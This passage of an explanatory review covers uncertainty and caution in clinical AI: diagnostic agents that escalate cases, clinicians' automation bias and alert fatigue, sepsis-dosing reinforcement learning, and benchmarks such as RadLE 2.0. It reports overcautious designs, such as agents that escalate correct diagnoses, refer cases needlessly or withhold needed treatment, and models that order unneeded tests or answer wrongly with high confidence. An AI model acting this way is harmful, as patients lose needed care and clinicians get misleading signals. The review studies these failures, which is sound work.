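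The paper also reports very large effect sizes, such as a Cohen's $d$ of 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's overall score. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, so a gain of 16.6 points implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Scores on individual cases must vary far more. The standard deviation probably measures the spread between the averages of the five runs, so the large $d$ would show that the gain was repeatable, but not that it was large for a typical patient.

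Asking a question in 97.3% of cases shows that the model follows an instruction to ask questions, but not that it recognises when it needs to. All 200 cases were difficult, so the test can't show whether BODHI would also question patients whose diagnosis was already clear. HealthBench scores a single reply, so nobody answered the questions, and it is unknown whether answers would have led to better diagnoses. The grid also depends on the model's own estimate of its confidence, which is often too high.

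Critical Data calls the results preliminary. According to MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*, the team is still introducing BODHI to clinicians in a Boston hospital system and building it into AI systems based on hospital records.

An experiment outside medicine suggests that such instructions can lower accuracy. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) added one sentence to the instructions of agents that may encounter conflicting information. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, GPT-5's escalation rate rose by 28 percentage points and its accuracy fell by 6. A prompt can easily make a model express doubt more often, but not necessarily in the right cases.

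### What do clinicians do with a confidence score?

Clinicians respond to an AI's displayed confidence, but this doesn't reliably make them more accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested this in breast cancer care with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI displayed low confidence, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis, but their performance did not change significantly ($p = 0.675$). When it displayed high confidence, their performance fell slightly ($p = 0.020$), perhaps because they relied on it too much.

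The null result for low confidence is imprecise, so the study can't rule out a benefit or a harm. The estimated effect on performance was −0.087, larger in magnitude than the −0.015 for high confidence. Even a justified warning might achieve nothing. If the AI and the clinician alone would each be right in 60% of the low-confidence cases, it makes no difference on average whose answer the clinician chooses.

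Several studies measured trust instead. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists trusted a pill-recognition system more when it displayed its uncertainty. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Residents' trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7.

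The physicians may have reviewed faster because they concentrated on the doubtful parts of each outline, which would be welcome, or because the display merely reassured them, which would be dangerous. Measuring trust and speed can't distinguish between these explanations; that would require counting the AI's errors that the physicians found and missed. The difference in time from the breast cancer study may arise because a low score for a whole case signals only that the reader should be careful, while a map of doubtful areas also shows where to look.

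Other kinds of help can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians used a system that explains its predictions but doesn't warn of uncertainty. Their confidence rose significantly ($p = 0.018$), but their accuracy did not, and they took about the same time. Senior clinicians checked the system's output more actively than junior ones did. Greater confidence without greater accuracy usually worsens clinicians' calibration, unless they were underconfident to begin with.

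### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

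| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures suggest that clinician review could lower accuracy when an agent escalates a case together with its own diagnosis. Decision2Care flagged 277 cases for review, and its diagnosis was wrong in 67 of them. If the reviewing clinicians had responded as the very experienced radiologists did, they would have corrected about 30 of the wrong diagnoses but also rejected about 37 of the 210 right ones. Accuracy on the flagged cases would have fallen from 76% to 73%, or to 65% if the clinicians had responded like the inexperienced radiologists.

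This is only an illustration, because rating a mammogram is a different task from diagnosing abdominal pain, and the radiologists were not warned that a suggestion might be wrong. A warning could weaken the bias, as the lower agreement in the breast cancer study suggests. The agent could also withhold its diagnosis until the clinician has formed an opinion, or altogether for unfamiliar kinds of patient, as *The Clinician's Veto* proposes.

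The effect is usually smaller outside such experiments. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a correct one in 1.5%. It also reduced the fractures they missed from 129 to 100. The AI was accurate enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm from bias.

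*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a larger gap, with clinicians diagnosing 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They also reported more confidence when the AI was active, whether or not its suggestion was right. The paper calls this increase significant, although its $p$-value of 0.058 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The developers plan to display the model's certainty beside its suggestions.

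Displaying an AI's uncertainty might warn clinicians when they most need it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that, when examiners looked for signs of disease in the lower oesophagus, wrong AI guidance led them to change their decisions incorrectly in 16.4% of cases. The examiners who made these changes tended to be unsure, and 45.8% of the AI's assessments in such cases were unstable. Reporting this instability would have warned the examiners most easily misled, but the study did not display any probabilities, so it can't show whether they would have heeded a warning.

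Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made a decision, received the AI's advice and could then change their answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they did not switch to its answer in 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their correct answer in 82 of 569 (14%). A warning of uncertainty could therefore have prevented few harmful changes in this group, and a trustworthy signal of high confidence might have helped more.

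### Alert fatigue

Too many warnings can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after a long series of false alarms. This effect is the opposite of automation bias. Zhang and colleagues' agent could well cause it, because the agent sent nearly five correct diagnoses for review with each wrong one.

The Aachen agent would probably have been even more tiring. By definition, half of all findings counted as unreliable, or four of the eight on an average X-ray. When given the flag, the agent escalated 84% of those, or about 3.4 findings per X-ray, compared with 2.6 when it was given the raw numbers. These figures exclude any reliable findings it escalated. One second reading could settle several findings, but a radiology department that had to recheck nearly every X-ray would gain little from the classifier.

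An uncertainty flag that marks fewer errors may help clinicians catch more of them. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 100 of 1,000 findings. A sensitive flag marks 79% of the errors and 30% of the correct findings, while a stricter one marks 60% and 10%. Suppose also that clinicians check half of the sensitive flag's warnings but 90% of the stricter one's, because a larger share of the stricter flag's warnings are justified. They would then check about 40 of the errors with the sensitive flag and 54 with the stricter one.

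| Flag | Errors marked | Correct findings marked | Warnings that are justified | Warnings checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 79 | 270 | 23% | 50% | about 40 |
| Stricter | 60 | 90 | 40% | 90% | 54 |

This problem gets worse as the classifier improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 findings were wrong, the sensitive flag would mark about 16 errors and 294 correct findings, so 95% of its warnings would be false alarms. A hospital that installed a better classifier would also need to raise the flag's cut-off.

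Alert fatigue and automation bias also complicate learning to defer. The method usually estimates a clinician's accuracy from diagnoses they made alone, but the same clinician may do worse with a wrong suggestion on the screen or at the end of a shift with 50 warnings. To choose the right cases to defer, the system would have to learn from clinicians already working with it, and update its estimates whenever a new cut-off changed how many cases they received.

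## How is caution built into agents that recommend treatment?

Recommending a treatment is harder than naming a disease, because the agent has to predict what each option will do to the patient. Unlike a blood test, a drug changes the patient's condition and therefore the choices that come next. The outcome may appear weeks later, after dozens of other decisions that could also have caused it. The agent can't experiment on patients, so it usually learns from hospital records, which contain the result of the treatment each patient received but not of the alternatives.

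Reinforcement learning deals with the delay by estimating a value $Q(s,a)$ for giving treatment $a$ in state $s$. This is the total reward the agent expects if it gives the treatment now and makes the best choices afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = E\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the patient's next state, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Training passes the reward for survival back through the earlier decisions, one step at a time.

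### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), but experts disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced an agent that recommends doses of both.

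The AI Clinician was developed using data from 17,083 intensive care stays. As *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains, the system sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It finds the best combination for each state by policy iteration, which calculates the value of the current policy, switches each state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

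On 79,073 stays from other hospitals, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' decisions. It recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the clinicians' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

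That last result is weaker than it sounds. Clinicians gave no vasopressor 83% of the time and the policy recommended none 70% of the time, so these periods overlapped at least 53% of the time. Vasopressor doses matched 58% of the time overall. More than nine in ten matches were therefore periods when clinicians gave no vasopressor and the policy recommended none, and patients who need no vasopressor are usually less ill.

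### Scoring a policy that no patient has followed

No doctor had followed the AI Clinician's advice, so its value of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which uses patients treated under one policy to estimate how they would have done under another. The usual method, importance weighting, counts a patient more heavily if the new policy would have been likely to choose the same treatments. Each patient's weight is

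$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clinicians}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a policy chooses the treatment the patient received at step $t$. Suppose three patients each had two treatment decisions.

| Patient | Clinicians' probability | New policy's probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 3.24 | Survived |
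| 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.225 | Died |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.016 | Survived |

Adding the survivors' weights and dividing by three gives an impossible survival rate of 109%. Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides by the total weight instead and gives $3.256/3.481 = 94\%$. But this figure depends almost entirely on patient 1 and would have been 0.4% if that patient had died. A common measure of how many patients effectively support an estimate is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which here is 1.15.

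The longer a patient's history, the less likely it is that their treatment matched the recommended policy at every step. The AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps per patient. If clinicians gave the recommended treatment half the time at each step, independently, only one patient in 16,384 would have been treated according to the policy throughout. Even at 80% agreement per step, only 4% would have. The estimate is therefore most reliable for a policy that differs little from what clinicians already do.

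The clinicians' probabilities are also uncertain, because another model has to estimate them. Wu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* (2024) that neural networks with similar accuracy can give very different probabilities. If the true probability of a treatment is 4% and the model estimates 2%, the weight doubles. Their method trains several such models on resampled data, and they report that it cut the variance of the evaluation by 30%.

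Resampling cannot correct for a cause that is missing from the records. For example, 1,000 patients could have identical records even though half are severely ill in a way that only the doctor at the bedside can see.

| Severity | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 96% | 450 | 90% |
| Severe | 450 | 60% | 50 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 63.6% | 500 | 85% |

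The drug helps both groups. If everyone received it, 78% of patients would survive, compared with 65% if no one did. But in the records, each patient appears to have had a 50% chance of getting the drug, so all treated patients get the same weight, as do all untreated patients. This gives estimated survival rates of 63.6% for treating everyone and 85% for treating no one. More records would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

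Jeter and colleagues reported a similar result when they criticized the AI Clinician. In most of their runs, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the method scores such a policy only on patients who received neither drug, and that these patients are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than clinicians give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients.

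The reply explains the strange result but doesn't restore much confidence in the method, since it can evidently rank a dangerous policy above ordinary care. Recommending more vasopressors also doesn't rule out other biases caused by unrecorded differences in how sick patients were. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that their estimator may be biased, and describe the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

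### Penalties for known dangers

The laboratory later worked with safety engineers to make the AI Clinician more cautious. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) describes a safety review that found no fixed rule stopping the agent from making obviously dangerous recommendations. Clinicians then listed extreme cases of under- and overdosing, such as giving more fluid to a patient who already has too much. The team added a penalty for each case and retrained the agent. The retrained agent made fewer unsafe recommendations than the original agent or human clinicians, and patients' expected survival under its recommendations remained high.

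This safeguard is sensible, but it covers only dangers listed in advance. The original AI Clinician already had a more general safeguard, which was to recommend only treatments that clinicians gave relatively often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of the patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment, but the recommendations for the other states had less support.

### Why rarely tried treatments look too good

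An agent that learns from records needs such a limit because it looks for the treatment with the highest estimated value, and the highest estimates are often the luckiest. Suppose a common treatment saves 70% of patients, and thousands of records confirm this. Ten other treatments save only 60%, but just five patients have received each of them. At least four of the five will survive 34% of the time, which makes that treatment look better than the common one. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is

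$$1 - (1 - 0.337)^{10} = 98\%.$$

The agent will almost certainly prefer a worse treatment, and there is a 55% chance that at least one of the ten will appear to save everyone.

An agent that learns only from records cannot try an overrated treatment, see it do badly and correct the estimate, as it could in a game. The error also spreads, because the formula for $Q$ uses the highest value available at the next step. Overrating a treatment on the second day raises the estimated value of any first-day treatment that leads to it.

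### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An ensemble can help identify estimates that make a treatment look good only by chance, because models trained on different samples of the records should disagree most about treatments that few patients received. For example, if five models predict a patient's chance of survival under two treatments, their predictions should vary more for the treatment with fewer patients.

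| Treatment | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.016 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.178 | 0.67 |

The agent scores each treatment by its mean minus $\lambda$ standard deviations. It recommends B if it uses only the mean ($\lambda = 0$) and A if it subtracts half a standard deviation ($\lambda = 0.5$). The choice switches to A when $\lambda$ is above $0.05/0.162 = 0.31$.

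Penalising a treatment for the uncertainty in its estimated benefit seems to conflict with the rule behind action thresholds, which is to minimise the expected loss and ignore the spread. The penalty is justified because when an agent chooses the treatment with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. However, the formula does not determine the right size for the penalty weight $\lambda$, so the designer has to decide how much expected benefit to give up for more certainty.

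The penalty also doesn't change the ranking when the models are equally unsure about every treatment, since it lowers all the scores by the same amount. An agent in that position should escalate the case.

### A sepsis agent with a model of the circulation

In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues used an uncertainty penalty in an agent trained on real sepsis records. Every hour, the agent scores nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

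The agent first estimates parts of the patient's condition that the monitors do not measure. Low blood pressure can mean that the heart pumps too little blood with each beat, which fluids may correct, or that the vessels are too relaxed, which calls for vasopressors. A simple model of the circulation links these causes:

$$\text{mean pressure} = \frac{\text{blood per beat} \times \text{heart rate} \times \text{resistance}}{60}.$$

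At 80 beats a minute, a blood pressure of 56 could mean that the heart is pumping 42 ml per beat against a resistance of 1, or 70 ml against a resistance of 0.6. A neural network uses the patient's history and earlier treatments to estimate which is more likely, but the measurements don't always determine a single answer.

The agent then uses distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the probability of each possible total reward instead of only the average. For patients who later died, these predictions often had two peaks, one near death and one near survival, up to 48 hours beforehand. This spread is mainly aleatoric. To measure epistemic uncertainty, Nanayakkara and colleagues trained 25 more networks on different samples of the records and measured how much their predictions differed. The score for each treatment is

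$$\beta\,\text{softmax}\big(Q(s,a)\big) + (1-\beta)\,G(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $G$ is the estimated probability that a clinician would choose the treatment and $u$ is the disagreement between the networks. The user sets $\beta$ and $\lambda$. A low $\beta$ keeps the agent close to what clinicians usually do, and a high $\lambda$ makes it avoid treatments whose effects it can't predict well.

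The networks disagreed more about unusual patients and about patients close to death, as they should. The agent recommended vasopressors for almost all patients near death, while clinicians gave them about 40% of the time and even less in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain this difference by noting that some families had decided with the doctors to stop intensive treatment, and the training data didn't include those decisions. The researchers do not claim that their policy would improve survival, and they give little weight to off-policy evaluation.

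### Asking an expert when the models disagree

*Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system that refers uncertain cases to an expert. The system includes a digital twin, a model that predicts how a patient's condition will change after each treatment. The agent first learns from past cases, considering only treatments that had at least a minimum probability under the policy that produced the data, and then continues to learn as new patients arrive.

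Five networks estimate the value of every treatment. For each treatment, the agent divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by their mean. It takes the largest of these ratios and applies a function that keeps the result below 1. If the result is above 0.2, the agent asks an expert. In the two-treatment example, B has a ratio of $0.178/0.76 = 0.23$, so the agent would ask.

Taking the largest ratio of standard deviation to mean among the treatments can cause needless referrals. A third treatment with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would trigger a referral because its ratio is 0.25, even though that treatment is clearly the worst of the three.

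Qin and colleagues tested the system only on synthetic patients, with a simulated expert. Partway through, they made the new patients about 22 years older to imitate a change in the population. The agent consulted the expert at 13% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for four other methods. But every method had a safety rate of 100%, so the experiment can't show that consulting the expert prevented any harm. The safety rate measures only how often recommendations pass fixed checks on vital signs and drug conflicts, not whether patients recover.

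### Learning to be cautious

In both systems, the designer sets a rule for what to do when the models disagree. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) instead let the agent discover which actions are safe in an unfamiliar situation. They train many networks to predict rewards, then choose a policy that does well even if the pessimistic ones are right. Each round of training draws $N$ networks, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy's performance under those $k$. In the earlier example, suppose the agent must choose between always giving A and always giving B. Using only the worst of the five predictions for each treatment scores A at 0.69 and B at 0.55, so the agent chooses A. Using all five scores each treatment by its mean, so the agent chooses B.

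In one experiment, the agent earned 1 point for labelling a handwritten digit correctly, nothing for a wrong label, and 0.25 for asking for help. It then received pictures of clothing, which no label fits. An agent with a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The most cautious version, which judged its actions by the worst-case reward across 20 networks, asked 89% of the time when it trained on one picture at a time. It still labelled at least 96% of ordinary digits correctly. Nobody had told it that asking for help was safe, but all the networks had learned that asking always earns 0.25, while their predictions for the other actions differed.

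The method was weaker in two other tests. When the agent had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures, it asked for help only 29% of the time. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the networks on 1% of the digits and added noise to the rewards, greater pessimism did not make the agent more cautious, because the networks had not learned that the reward for help was constant. An agent trained on little data about a disease might fail to recognise a safe treatment for the same reason.

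The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the rewards. In medicine, the agent is usually unsure how a drug will affect the patient, while everyone agrees that survival is good. The experiments used images and a simple driving game, so they are not evidence of any benefit to patients.

### When caution goes too far

Asking for help was always safe in the digit game, but sepsis treatment has no equally safe option. For the dying patients in the 2022 study, the agent predicted a higher risk of death from giving no treatment than from any other choice. If the records contained few patients who received a necessary drug, a large uncertainty penalty could lead the agent to withhold it. This may not have been a problem in that study, where the networks' predictions differed less, on average, for vasopressors than for other options.

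Conservative Q-learning, a method that lowers the estimated value of any treatment outside the data, was too cautious in Qin and colleagues' tests on synthetic patients. It earned an average reward of 16.3, compared with 37.7 for their agent, although both had a safety rate of 99.9%. Its results also varied much more than their agent's, so instability may explain part of the difference.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) applies a similar idea to danger by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026) that this can make everything look dangerous, so the agent can't learn which actions are safer. Their method makes the estimates more pessimistic where the model is uncertain, and doubles that added pessimism where predicted harm is above average.

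Bethell and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robotics and control tasks, none of them medical. It had lower safety costs than the older conservative method in five tasks and higher rewards in four, but many of the differences were small relative to the variation in the results. They also report a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, but this seems to refer to a single task and a comparison with an agent that had no safety training. In that task, the older method had a lower safety cost than theirs.

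### Testing the advice on physicians

After the 2018 paper, Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced a plan to trial the AI Clinician in British hospitals. Progress toward clinical use has been slow across the field. According to the 2026 review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

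In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) came closer to a prospective test than the studies above. They first used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a sepsis agent on the records of 6,928 patients. The agent's recommendations scored better overall than the treatment patients had received, but significantly worse in complex cases.

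Sivaraman and colleagues based two of the criteria for complexity on the agent's own output, checking whether it found at least four plausible treatment plans and whether those plans were at least two steps apart on the grid of doses. An agent could use the same signals to decide when to escalate, but the evidence that its advice is worse in these cases has the usual weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

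The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice from the agent. Physicians who always followed its recommendations would have chosen the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who received a less prescriptive type of advice. Unlike the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms, these physicians often improved on bad advice, probably because it led them to reconsider their own assessment. The experiment measured decisions about prepared cases, so it can't show whether the advice would have helped patients survive.

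## How is safety tested, and what have the tests found?

A safety test has to measure how much harm an agent's mistakes would do, as well as how many it makes. The sepsis experiment scored physicians by how often they chose the best treatment, so a slightly low dose counted the same as a dangerous one. A test of a diagnostic agent should count the severe diseases it misses, the wrong diagnoses it gives so confidently that nobody reviews them, and the unnecessary tests and escalations. It should also check whether these mistakes fall mainly on one group of patients.

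Suppose that two agents each see 1,000 patients and get the leading diagnosis right for 900, and that clinicians correct every wrong diagnosis they receive. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm done by one needless test.

| Outcome | Harm per case | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease missed, no review | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Milder disease misdiagnosed, no review | 5 | 70 | 38 |
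| Wrong diagnosis escalated | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| Correct diagnosis escalated | 1 | 20 | 140 |
| Needless test | 1 | 50 | 150 |
| Total harm | | 1,440 | 740 |

Both agents are 90% accurate, but B does about half as much harm, even though it orders three times as many needless tests and escalates five times as many cases. The ranking depends on the weights. If a missed severe disease were only ten times as bad as a needless test, A would do slightly less harm (540 versus 560), and at a ratio of 12.5 they would do equal harm. A safety test that reports each row separately lets a hospital apply its own weights.

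The totals still don't show whether the harm is concentrated in one group. If both of the severe diseases that B missed were in a group of 20 pregnant patients, B would have missed a severe disease in 10% of that group and in nobody else. Two cases could easily be a coincidence, though, and rare harms in small groups are hard to measure. Even an agent that misses no severe disease in 200 patients could have a true miss rate of 1.5%, because an agent with that rate would miss none in 200 patients about 5% of the time ($0.985^{200}$).

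### What an 80% failure rate means

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested 21 LLMs on 29 published teaching cases. In each case, the model first proposes a differential diagnosis from the early findings, then chooses tests, names the final diagnosis and plans treatment. The researchers ran every case three times and collected 16,254 responses. The study's best-known result is that the models failed on more than 80% of early differentials.

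The questions ask for every option that applies, and an answer counts as a failure here if it omits any correct option or includes any wrong one. A model can therefore be right about most diseases and still fail most questions. For example, if a question has ten options and the model has an independent 85% chance of judging each one correctly, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time ($0.85^{10}$), which is a failure rate of about 80%.

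The paper's other scores suggest that the models' lists were much better than the failure rate implies. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The researchers also plotted each model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on a pentagon and divided its area by the area for perfect scores:

$$\text{PrIME-LLM} = \frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}.$$

Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.78. To reach that score, it needed at least 45% accuracy on differentials, even if it was perfect on the other four kinds of question. Accuracy therefore seems to include credit for partly correct answers.

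Rao and colleagues introduced the area score to reward balanced performance. It separates the models more widely than accuracy does, mostly because it multiplies accuracies together, which roughly squares them. Squaring accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, close to the area score's actual range of 0.64 to 0.78. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

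Reports of the result left out the strict definition. A press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that all the models failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Business Standard then reported that chatbots had misdiagnosed over 80% of early cases. A patient would reasonably take this to mean that four out of five early answers are wrong, which the study did not find.

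The models were still weakest at differentials and strongest at final diagnoses, where failure rates were below 40%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The gap could matter in practice because the differential determines which tests come next. In an interview with Medical Economics, one of the researchers gives the example of a stroke patient whose care is delayed by an hour while a model works through diseases that should not have been on its list. The study could not observe such a delay because every model received the next set of findings, no matter how poor its list was.

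The failure rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. Leaving out a heart attack and adding an unlikely infection each count as one failure, although the first may kill the patient and the second may lead to one needless blood test. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians preserve their uncertainty. This may be true, but the scores don't establish it, because a model fails whether it lists too many diseases or too few. The study doesn't measure calibration either, because the researchers didn't ask the models for probabilities.

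Failure rates were highest for young and middle-aged adults and did not differ consistently between the sexes. In a separate regression, neither age nor sex significantly predicted accuracy. With only 29 cases, each age group contains few patients, so the age differences may come from the diseases those patients happened to have.

The researchers turned off web search and any optional reasoning setting, which probably lowered the scores. The public cases may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised them. Only one medical student marked each response, which could also have affected the scores. The study did not compare the models with physicians.

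Another study from the same month seems to contradict it. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, a paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on 76 emergency department cases. Physicians who did not know the source of each list of possible diagnoses rated the model's lists as equal to or better than those of attending physicians at every stage. At triage, when the least was known, the model identified a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The two studies used different cases and models, but scoring alone could explain much of the disagreement, because a list that includes the right disease but misses two others would count as a success in this study and a failure in the other.

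### RadLE 2.0 and the value of "I don't know"

RadLE 2.0, a set of 200 difficult radiology cases from Ashoka University in India, measures confidence directly. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

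The maximum score works out at 10 points per case. Two models that would each diagnose 100 of the 200 cases correctly can get very different scores. If one answers every case with full confidence, it gains 1,000 points, loses 1,000 and scores zero. If the other answers "I don't know" in 60 of the cases it would have got wrong, it loses 400 points on the remaining 40 and scores 600.

A confident wrong answer loses as many points as a confident right answer gains, so answering with full confidence has a positive expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

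This doesn't guarantee that a model scores highest by reporting its confidence honestly, because that also depends on the points for the middle levels. Suppose a correct answer at levels 1 to 4 earned 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points, and a wrong answer lost the same number. If $p$ is the probability of being correct, the expected score at level $k$ would be $2.5k(2p - 1)$, which rises with $k$ whenever $p$ is above 50%. A model that was 55% sure would then do best by reporting full confidence, and a model that was 45% sure would do best by declining to answer, so neither would have a reason to report a middle level.

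An intermediate rating is worth choosing only if a wrong answer at that level loses fewer points than a right one gains. If a middle level gained 6 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, its expected score would be $9p - 3$, where $p$ is the probability of being right. The best choice would then be "I don't know" when $p$ is below 33%, the middle level between 33% and 64%, and full confidence above that. With more levels, such a table approximates a proper scoring rule.

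The test also applies the same 50% threshold for a confident answer to a broken finger and a brain haemorrhage. Requiring 90% certainty would mean deducting 90 points for each confident error. A hospital could set different deductions for different diseases, since a model that is reliable on fractures may not be reliable on tumours.

Different models led on different measures. Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing over cases to a specialist. The handover score combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes on doubtful ones. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. The open-weight models and those trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often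 wrong with medium or high confidence.

These results can't be converted into error rates for ordinary scans. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test as a deliberately unrepresentative collection of complex cases. On that version, Gemini 3.0 Pro was right 51% of the time, trainees 45% and board-certified radiologists 83%. The best model two months earlier scored about 30%, so accuracy on such cases can improve quickly. A hospital would still need to know how often a model is confidently wrong about its routine chest X-rays.

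### Too many tests, or too few?

An unsure agent can avoid missing a disease by ordering another test, so a safety test has to check for both needless tests and missed care. A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* describes, checked six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for both. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and their colleagues based the scenarios on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments of little value. In one scenario, a young man who has lower back pain after helping a friend move house doesn't need a scan. In its counterpart, a woman needs a scan because she has had breast cancer and has new back pain that gets worse at night.

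The models recommended an unnecessary test or treatment in 5.4% of the responses where none was needed, and wrongly advised against a necessary one in 0.6% of the responses where one was needed. If a missed intervention is nine times as harmful as a needless one, as in the earlier treatment example, the two kinds of error do equal harm when equal numbers of patients do and don't need the intervention. In a clinic where most patients don't need it, the needless interventions would do more harm.

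Most of the needless tests came from two of the 15 recommendations. Swan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that the models recommended an unneeded electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients. They recommended an unneeded ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid nodules found by chance.

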